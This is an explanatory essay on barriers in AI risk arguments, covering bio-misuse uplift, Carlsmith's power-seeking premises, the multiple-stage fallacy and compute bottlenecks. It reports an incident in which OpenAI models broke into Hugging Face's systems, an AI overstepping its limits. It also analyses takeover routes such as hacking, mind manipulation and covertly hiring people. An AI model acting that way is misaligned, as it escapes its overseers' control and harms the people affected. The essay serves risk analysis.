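# Neglect of inhibiting factors in arguments that a dangerous AI capability will emerge

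## What inhibiting factors are and what it means to neglect them

An inhibiting factor, or barrier, is anything that makes a step between an AI capability and a harm less likely to succeed. It may be a skill the attacker lacks, a price they won't pay, a safeguard, a lack of motive or a law of physics. An argument that AI will become dangerous has to describe what makes the harm more likely, and it can neglect the barriers by giving them too little weight. An argument that AI is safe can make the opposite mistake by relying on a barrier that is weak or about to fail. Examples of each mistake are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that either is systematic.

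A novice who wants to produce a dangerous pathogen might ask a chatbot for help with the laboratory work. He needs a workable plan, materials, equipment, enough manual skill to carry the plan out, and some way of using the result to cause harm. Part of this has become easier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes AI systems that give laboratory instructions, troubleshoot errors and tailor their advice to the user, faster than he could manage with internet searches. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. But he still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The chatbot may refuse to help, and a firm that sells synthetic DNA may screen his order. He may also lose interest, and he cannot make cells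 grow faster.

A risk pathway is the sequence of steps from the capability to the stated harm, and an enabling factor is anything that makes a step more likely to succeed. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm with AI, by which steps, and what each step requires. It should include barriers from the start. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a well-formed scenario should identify where existing barriers may succeed or fail.

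*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the harm as lying behind a gate that each actor climbs towards on a ladder. A state or a trained virologist starts with many rungs in place, and a novice starts with few. AI adds some rungs but leaves gaps between others. On this account, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm, so the same model can be dangerous when one actor uses it and close to useless for another.

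### Five kinds of barrier

In biology, the most obvious barrier is probably a lack of skill or material. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes several types of tacit knowledge, which AI assistants would affect differently. Assistants may remain largely unable to supply "somatic" knowledge, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette. They may well supply "weak" tacit knowledge, which covers the small adjustments to a protocol that nobody wrote down but somebody could have. They may also supply "communal" knowledge, which normally requires people from several specialisms.

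Developers do try to test for tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on multiple-choice questions whose answers are supposed to be known only to people who work in the field or have tried the protocol themselves. Every model in the comparison scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of PhDs, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%. However, multiple-choice questions can only test weak tacit knowledge, the kind that can be put into words, so a high score is very little evidence of manual skill.

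Chatbots can't supply materials such as reagents. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, addresses the objection that reagents and equipment are the true bottleneck. It replies that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, and that some knowledge helps people get around controls on materials. The point about automation is a reason to doubt that the barrier is permanent, but it doesn't show that the barrier is already gone. The material barrier looks much stronger for nuclear weapons. CSIS points out that AI supplies neither enriched uranium nor centrifuges, though it may help a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

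Cost and delay deter people who could succeed, but only by spending more money or time than they are willing to. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists monetary cost as a possible barrier alongside access to computers, restricted materials and laboratories. According to a footnote, money may matter less as training and adapting models becomes cheaper. AI progress reduces the time needed for intellectual work, such as reading, planning and writing code, much faster than it reduces the time spent waiting for experiments. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated protein designs often fail and need real-world testing, but that the tools can still speed up the research overall because the design stage used to take so long.

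Active defence covers refusals by the model, filters on its output, screening of DNA orders, disease surveillance, and the people who defend computer networks. People have to maintain these barriers, which can be nominally in place without working. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He also worries that companies will drop their filters to save money; in some of Anthropic's models, the filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model. Users can strip safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone may download, and a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. AI also strengthens defenders, so whether AI progress raises or lowers these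 barriers depends on whether attackers or defenders adopt it first. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

Lack of motive gets less attention than it deserves. Amodei argues that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do it may be negatively correlated, because people who get the necessary training tend to be stable and have a lot to lose. AI could break this correlation by giving everyone else the ability. In a hypothetical population of a million, one person in ten thousand has the motive and one in a thousand has the ability. If the two are independent, the expected number of people with both is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001, or 0.1, and a negative correlation makes it smaller. If everyone gains the ability,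 the number rises to 100, whatever the correlation was before.

But 100 may be the wrong figure, because someone who wants to kill may not want to spend months on laboratory work that could infect him first. Amodei himself calls this the best objection to his view, then dismisses it as "very flimsy protection", since motives change, terrorists can be patient and one attack is enough. These are good reasons not to rely on the barrier, but they don't show how many people would both want to kill and be willing to do the work, which an estimate of the risk requires.

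Physical limits are the only barriers that AI progress cannot erode, but they may be too far away to block anything. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* places the human brain's learning efficiency, often assumed to be near the ceiling for AI, well below the true limit. It roughly estimates that training efficiency could improve by 9 to 17 orders of magnitude in total. Those figures are very uncertain, but even the low end leaves room for a billionfold improvement. A supposed physical limit may also turn out not to be one. The scarcity of fissile material, for example, depends on supply and policing, and both can change.

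### Capability, use and harm

These arguments often make three claims together: that a model will have a capability, that people will be able to use it, and that harm will follow. Each claim needs its own evidence, and different barriers could prevent each from coming true.

Shortages of data or energy could stop a capability from appearing, and so could a decision to leave pathogen data out of a model's training. A capability that does appear is still only a potential. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability this way, as the ability to advance an adversary along a misuse path. Actual harm also depends on where people deploy the model, what the user intends and any filtering of the output.

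Usability depends on the person as much as on the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this schematically as

C_eff = f(C_user, C_AI, X)

where C_eff is what the user can do with help, C_user what he can do alone, C_AI the capability of the system, and X the outside access available to the assisted process. The formula contains no numbers and does not assume that help always helps. Its use is as a reminder that C_AI can rise a long way while C_eff hardly moves, if the user can't tell good advice from bad or has no bench to work at. The quantity that matters is uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system compared with the best tools available without it. Uplift can differ from one step to the next. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, by CSIS's account, while a laboratory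 trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing several stages of practical work.

For harm to follow, somebody has to try, succeed and do damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the risk into the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without them, and all four components contributed. These are tentative model estimates, not counts of attacks. The division helps because an inhibiting factor can reduce any of the four components. For example, a test of whether an AI can find a software flaw does not account for a defence that halves the damage per attack.

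The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from a body within the American standards agency NIST, makes much the same point about misuse in general. Harm often requires a chain of tasks, of which the model helps with only some, and bad actors may already have tools that suit them better. This is the reason for the concept of marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what existing technology allows, given existing defences. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes this in its calculations by separating the harm that would occur without AI from the additional harm that AI enables. A model may give each user a lot of uplift but add little marginal risk if hardly anyone wants to misuse it or the defences catch most of those who try. Modest uplift can add a lot of marginal risk when it is spread over a very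 large number of willing attackers.

A common shortcut is to measure a capability and report the result as the risk. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. They add that analyses built on such scores often miss how attackers behave and exactly how harm would occur.

### Neglect, overreliance and the single wrong forecast

Neglect means leaving an inhibiting factor out of an argument or giving it less weight than the evidence supports. Overreliance means giving it more weight than the evidence supports or assuming that it will last. Showing that someone has made either error requires an independent estimate of how strong the factor is. The same person can make both errors, for instance by ignoring the difficulty of getting materials while trusting a chatbot's refusals completely.

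A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Overreliance is a natural concern in safety cases, and the remedy is to look for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim in the case might be false.

Amodei's history of the debate seems to accuse sceptics of relying too much on inhibiting factors. He recalls that in 2023 they held that chatbots added nothing to what Google could provide. When that became hard to maintain, they said instead that the models couldn't help with a whole project. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The account fairly shows how a barrier can seem solid until it disappears, but it is one side's description of how the other side changed its position. The two objections also concern different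 claims. The first is about capability, whether the models provide new information, and the second is about use, whether anyone can complete a project with that information, so a sceptic could have been wrong about the first and right about the second.

One failed prediction doesn't prove either error. Somebody who gives an event a 10% chance has not made a mistake just because it happens or doesn't happen. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty separate attacks a 10% chance. The chance that none occurs is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so seeing no attacks is only weak evidence of alarmism. Seeing six would be much stronger evidence that the forecasts were too low, because the chance of that is about 1%. Both calculations assume that the attacks are independent. Attacks that rely on the same model or the same gap in defence are not, so in practice it takes more cases than this to show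 either error. A forecast can also fail for reasons unrelated to barriers, such as the capability arriving earlier or later than expected.

*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) gives the relevant definition of bias. A belief is biased when it departs systematically, rather than at random, from what a rational reading of the evidence would give.

### Precaution without belief

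Behaviour is a poor guide to belief when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Johnson (2013) gives the example of smoke alarms, which designers deliberately make too sensitive because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm. This choice doesn't show that the designers expect a fire every time an alarm goes off.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for when a safeguard is worth having. Suppose it costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. The average loss without the safeguard is pL, so the safeguard is worth having when pL is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. With C = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 1%, so a person who is 98% sure that the loss won't occur should still pay for the safeguard. If the safeguard works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%.

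McKay and Efferson reach the same rule using z, the loss from wrongly failing to act divided by the loss from wrongly acting. Someone who reliably picks the better option should act when their belief is at least 1/(1 + z). In the example, a needless safeguard loses 1 and a missing one loses a net 99, so z is 99 and the threshold is again 1%. The threshold falls fast at first, from 50% when the two losses are equal to 10% when failing to act is nine times as bad. Their running example is George Clooney deciding whether to approach a woman. If he needs only a 1% chance of success and knows that 2% of women are receptive, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time, even though his beliefs are accurate.

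A developer that adds safeguards does not necessarily think an attack is likely. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant capability threshold. Anthropic could not rule it out, so it released the model in 2025 under stricter protections. Amodei would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he still supports serious measures.

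The rule can help justify a safeguard, but a document that calls an attack likely still has to be right about the likelihood. The value of p also matters to the decision. If a fair count of the barriers would lower p from 2% to 0.5%, the safeguard in the example is no longer justified, and neglecting those barriers has led to a bad decision. People may also be tempted to make L enormous. The threshold then drops below any probability they can estimate, and the argument will justify almost anything, including safeguards whose burden on legitimate researchers nobody has included in C.

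### Three tests of asymmetry

If either error is systematic it should leave traces in what people write, what they predict and what they choose to check.

A document neglects inhibiting factors if it fails to list them or estimate them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that assessors account for attackers' motives, capacity and number, physical barriers, society's preparedness and the tools attackers already have. A threat model that mentions "access to materials" but gives it no weight still largely neglects that factor. A safety argument that names a barrier without estimating how long it will last is just as inadequate. Omissions aren't always due to bias, though. Authors sometimes withhold detail about biological risks because publishing it could help an attacker.

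Predictions need a different check, for whether they tend to err in one direction. The same guidance suggests that developers document how their past risk assessments compare with the actual impact of similar models. Detecting a consistent bias takes many forecasts with clear outcomes, preferably from people with different leanings, including superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments). Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm need separate scores, because a person can easily underestimate how soon models will gain a capability while overestimating the harm it will cause, and a combined score would let the two errors cancel out.

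The remaining test is whether welcome and unwelcome results get equal scrutiny. A developer about to release a model hopes for a low score on a dangerous task, while a researcher who wants to demonstrate a danger hopes for a high one. The draft guidance itself treats results unequally. It suggests cheap tests to indicate that a model lacks a dangerous capability, followed by more expensive and precise ones if the cheap tests are inconclusive or point to a risk. The second round will weed out false alarms but not false reassurances, which never reach it, so the remaining errors will tend to understate the danger.

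This may be acceptable if the test is easier than the real task, since a model that fails the test will presumably fail the task too. But that inference depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. If they make little effort, a low score is weak evidence of what the model can do. The guidance asks testers to maximise performance and to allow for any gap between their own effort and what an attacker could apply.

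## How chains, alternative routes and bottlenecks change the estimated risk

An assessor can give every barrier on a risk pathway a sensible probability and still get the overall risk badly wrong, because the total depends on how the steps combine. An argument is conjunctive when every step has to succeed, so each extra step lowers the estimate. It is disjunctive when any one of several routes is enough, so each extra route raises the estimate. Two writers put the probability of much the same AI catastrophe at 5% and 77%, and they disagree about how much of that gap comes from the form of the argument.

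### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conjunctive argument is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated how likely AI systems were to permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He considered APS systems, which are advanced (they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy), planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategically aware (they understand what gaining power would do for them). Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

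| Premise | Probability | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Progress in AI is too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems without these properties do most jobs well enough |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking works, and tests expose many of the problems |
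| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures give warning, and developers have strong reasons to avoid a disaster |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | The world responds in time |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A future run by such systems turns out to be valuable anyway |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

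Most of the barriers are in the premises about alignment, large-scale damage and disempowerment. If those three premises were certain, the estimate would be 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 49%. Carlsmith's confidence in the barriers therefore lowers his estimate about tenfold, and a reader who thinks he overrates them will get a much higher number even if they accept everything he says about the pace of AI progress.

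He asked readers to treat the figures as rough. When he used low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regards the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

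### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, thought 5% was much too low. Carlsmith had also given a three-premise version of the argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) assigned the same premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

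Much of this is a disagreement about how strong the barriers are. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to alert people before a really large one. Soares doubts there will be many such warnings, because he thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expects society to fail to act on any warnings it gets. His example is the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a $10 trillion warning. Even after it, he says, governments did not ban experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the reaction to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thinks an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would provoke research bans and threats of war. Both rely mostly on a few analogies, which support different conclusions.

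Soares also objects that splitting an argument into more steps can lower the estimate, because someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. With n steps, the answer then drifts towards 1 in 2^n, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that the format produced most of it. When Soares tried the six-premise version himself, he got 69%, down from 77% with three premises, even though he knew about the effect and was trying to correct for it. Getting 77% from six steps requires an average (geometric mean) of about 96% per step, compared with Carlsmith's 61%, and many people would feel overconfident giving such a high probability six times.

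The coin-flip comparison is weak evidence. Anyone with moderate views about the premises would get an estimate in that range, whether those views were right or wrong. Carlsmith's estimate also stayed near 5% when he cut the premises from six to three, although the change in format alone would have raised it. This doesn't rule out that the format influenced him, because he adjusted the numbers to be consistent across versions and admitted that he had got used to thinking in six steps.

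Carlsmith's main defence of multiplying probabilities is that some arguments are conjunctive, meaning that several things must all be true. Multiplying is the right way to assess a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The skill lies in working out how many separate claims an argument needs. Carlsmith thinks three is close to the minimum for AI catastrophe: the technology has to arrive, aligning it has to be hard, and people have to fail to align it.

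### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares was applying an older criticism from Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which discusses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and gave him about a 50% chance at each. Trump had passed the first four when Yudkowsky wrote. By Silver's reasoning, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

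Eliezer Yudkowsky, another MIRI researcher, thinks people who use the method usually make three mistakes. They update too little when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. They treat a stage as necessary when there is another way round it. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a writer can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. He recommends never using the method.

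Trump's win alone doesn't show that 2% was a bad forecast in August 2015. The comparison between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it isolates what Silver's numbers implied once Trump had passed the first four stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later reference article, makes this distinction and calls the fallacy only "purported". It adds that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place, so the sixth stage was not really separate.

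Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is a theorem and does not require the events to be independent. If the answer is wrong, at least one input is wrong, or the writer has confused the probability of one path with the probability of the outcome.

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cronics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defends the method, saying that he made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he looked for alternative routes and found none likely enough to matter. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine yourself properly surprised by several successes in a row. His first version also had so many categories for miscellaneous failures that they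 alone gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected.

Kaufman points out that businesses multiply conditional probabilities to predict how many people will get through each step of a sales process, and that this works much better than guessing the total. That is a good argument for multiplication, but a company can measure how many people complete each step. We have no such data on how often Carlsmith's fifth premise holds when the first four do. The sales example shows that the method works when the conditional probabilities come from data, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint about what happens when people have to imagine them.

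In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five possible barriers to the catastrophe. He put a 10% chance on nobody building superintelligent agents, 70% on ordinary training aligning them, 70% on better methods working if ordinary training doesn't, 60% on people shutting the project down after a near miss, and 20% on the AI being unable to win. The chance that all five barriers fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier barriers had failed.

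Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so isn't enough. Harms objects in particular to taking an "outside view" of each step, which means relying on general uncertainty instead of thinking about the specific world in which the earlier barriers have failed. If ordinary training and then every better method have failed, alignment is probably very hard or the people in charge are careless, and careless people are less likely to notice a near miss. This seems right, but it only shows that the later probabilities should change, and a critic still has to say by how much.

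### When barriers fail together

Three barriers stand between an attacker and some harm, and each fails with probability 0.5. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time.

Now suppose that a common cause affects all of them, such as whether the organisation that maintains them is competent. Half the time it is incompetent and each barrier fails with probability 0.9. The other half of the time it is competent and each fails with probability 0.1. Each barrier taken alone still fails half the time, but the chance that all three fail is

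0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

or 36.5%, nearly three times as high. An assessor who multiplied 0.5 by itself would have given the barriers far too much credit, which is overreliance, even though the estimate for each barrier was exactly right.

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer if the assessor estimates them correctly. The first barrier fails with probability 0.5. Its failure is evidence of incompetence, so the probability that the second fails rises to 0.82, and after two failures the probability for the third is 0.89. The product, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, is again about 0.365. Yudkowsky and Soares say people fail to write down rising numbers like these. Soares thinks that if the first few stages of a predicted catastrophe have happened, some force is probably driving all the stages, so the later ones should get extreme probabilities.

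Carlsmith accepts part of this. He told Soares that he had been thinking of raising his probability for disempowerment, because AI that causes a trillion dollars of damage may usually go on to take over. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would double his overall estimate to about 10%. He sees less reason to link some of the other premises. For instance, the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with how soon the technology arrives or how well governments respond.

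Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen people to review Carlsmith's report, and most gave their own probabilities for the premises. Reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the others higher probabilities too. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises, 13 are positive. These correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same few people's answers about six premises. The pattern is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the signs were independent coin flips, which would give at least 13 positives only 0.4% of the time.

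Nine of the reviewers gave a single figure for each of the six premises. Multiplying the average figures for the premises gives a total risk of 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own figures and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%, twice as much, because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise were often pessimistic about the rest. Two of the nine account for nearly three quarters of that average, so the 11.2% is fragile. A panel that votes on each premise separately and then multiplies the results can easily report half the average risk implied by its members' own estimates.

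The estimates of superforecasters who reviewed the report in 2023 had a similar gap. Their combined figures for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%, but their combined estimate for the whole argument was 1%. They were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive and be hard to align, but also far more confident that something would stop those systems from causing enormous damage or taking over.

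When reviewers who rate one premise as likely also rate the others as likely, this may show only that some people are generally pessimistic, rather than that the events are correlated. The pattern still matters for the estimate if a reader isn't sure which reviewers understand the world best, because learning that an early premise had come true would be a reason to trust the pessimists more about the later ones.

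### Alternative routes

A shared cause makes it more likely that all the barriers fail, but also that they all hold. In the example with three barriers, the chance that at least one fails drops from 87.5% if they are independent to 63.5% with the shared cause. So correlation raises the risk when an attacker has to get past every barrier and lowers it when getting past any one of them is enough.

Soares's view of AI risk is mostly of the second sort. Carlsmith told him that stories of an AI overpowering humanity become harder to tell without nanotechnology and biotechnology, especially if the AI's hacking ability is limited. Soares replied with a list he thought was easily sufficient: unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and undiscovered physics. They therefore disagree about how many routes there are and how likely each one is.

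Suppose there are five independent routes and each has a 20% chance of working. The chance that none works is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one does is 67%. But if all five need the same input, and that input is available only 30% of the time, the total can't exceed 30% however many routes anyone thinks of. For each route to keep its overall 20% chance, it must work two thirds of the time when the input is there. The total is then

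0.3 × (1 − (1/3)^5) = 0.299

or about 30%, less than half the independent figure. If the 20% had already taken the input for granted, the answer would be lower still, at 0.3 × 0.67, or 20%. Authors of disjunctive arguments rarely say which of these they mean.

The input might be a regulated material, an AI that wants to take over, or the ability to get physical work done. Soares thinks the last is easy to get, because an AI with an internet connection could earn money and hire people who never meet it. If so, requiring it hardly lowers the estimated risk. Otherwise, the requirement makes several of his routes less likely at once, and adding more routes that share it won't help his argument.

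Some writers call the corresponding error the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. Someone reluctant to go below 5% for any of them will get 40%. Harms gives a similar example, though he uses it to attack the outside view. Someone who decides that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence sounds reasonable for each of the next hundred years has accepted a 63% chance that it kills everyone within the century. Thinking up more routes raises the estimate as easily as a sceptic's thinking up more stages lowers it.

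The same argument can be put in either form. If catastrophe requires all six of Carlsmith's premises to be true, survival requires only one to be false. Carlsmith restated his argument this way and got about 95% for survival. Soares was unimpressed, because giving each premise a probability near 50% would push the survival estimate towards 63/64, just as it pushes the catastrophe estimate towards 1/64. He thinks the proper comparison is with an argument in which survival requires several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

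Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three conditions. If survival is certain when all three hold and has even a 30% chance when they don't, the total is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%, about double the 22.5% chance that all three hold. So the illustration treats helpful conditions as strictly necessary, the same mistake Yudkowsky found in conjunctive arguments for optimism. Soares has since written a much longer list of things he thinks must go right, and he admits there that they are correlated. He says adding more problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competently humanity will behave.

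Real cases usually combine chains and alternative routes. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a disaster that occurs if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 does. If their probabilities are independent and equal to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively, the route through C1 and C2 has a 20% chance and the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Misuse of AI generally has this structure, because there are many possible attackers and each has to complete a chain of steps. Attackers can have training and safeguards in common, just as routes can have inputs in common. For example, a published method for removing a model's safeguards helps every attacker who was stuck at that step.

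### Bottlenecks and automated AI research

The steps considered so far either succeed or fail, but many barriers only slow a process. The effect of such a barrier depends on how well extra amounts of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The most important example in AI forecasting is the argument that AI will speed up its own development. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI can do AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. Automated researchers would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more and better automated researchers, who would then improve the algorithms further. The scenario *AI 2027* depends on this loop.

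AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips, which nobody can copy the way they copy software. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. The exponent r measures how easily one input replaces the other, and economists often report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). When r is above 0 (σ above 1), the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. When r is below 0 (σ below 1), they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other.

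If a = 0.5 and K = 1, output is 1 when L = 1. When r is negative, L^r shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, which leaves Y = 0.5^(1/r). For r = −1, output approaches 2, so even unlimited research labour would only double the rate of progress. For r = −0.2, the limit is 32 times the starting rate.

| r | σ | Output with 100 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
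|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 35 | about 320,000 | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses r = −0.2 and estimates a maximum pace of about 30 times the current one. The research group Epoch AI has argued from the case where inputs are complements that a shortage of compute would hold back an acceleration driven by software alone.

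A ceiling of 32 times the current pace rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it would be a poor safeguard. Ten years of progress would take less than four months at that pace, compared with five years at twice the current pace. Whether a dangerous capability arrives before anyone has prepared for it depends on how high the ceiling is, and debating whether growth is "explosive" can distract from this.

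The ceiling is also sensitive to a, which gets much less attention than r. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If OpenAI divided its budget efficiently between the two, compute's share of the spending implies that a is about 0.59. The ceiling at r = −0.2 then falls from 32 to 14.

### Measuring the bottleneck

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought. It used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using a lot more compute per researcher.

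They did, and the baseline estimate is σ = 2.58. At that value, compute would not be a hard limit. But frontier models also grew enormously, so experiments at close to full scale came to need far more compute. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version therefore counts how many such experiments a company can run, by dividing its research compute by the compute it uses to train its models. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate drops to σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and the ceiling in the table would be 1.

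Neither estimate is very reliable. Controlling for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct. The alternative has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes in advance the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

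The baseline estimate is also less stable than it first appears. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but when they calculate compute prices differently, σ falls to 0.89, and a value below 1 indicates complements. With a standard error of about 0.1, that estimate is too imprecise to tell complements from substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

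Their theory shows why so much seems to depend on which side of 1 the answer falls. They write the improvement in algorithm quality, A, as

dA/dt = θ A^φ F^λ

where F is the CES output, θ is a constant, λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way, and φ describes whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ−1) × F^λ. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI. If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to A, since better algorithms mean more AI researchers, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1. That is much easier to meet, though the evidence on whether it holds is mixed.

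In the short run the threshold matters less. With a = 0.5, a value of σ = 0.89 caps output at about 270 times its starting level. A hundredfold increase in labour would multiply output by about 7, compared with 10 when σ is exactly 1. A government or a safety team would notice little difference between the two cases for quite a while, even though only the second allows an explosion.

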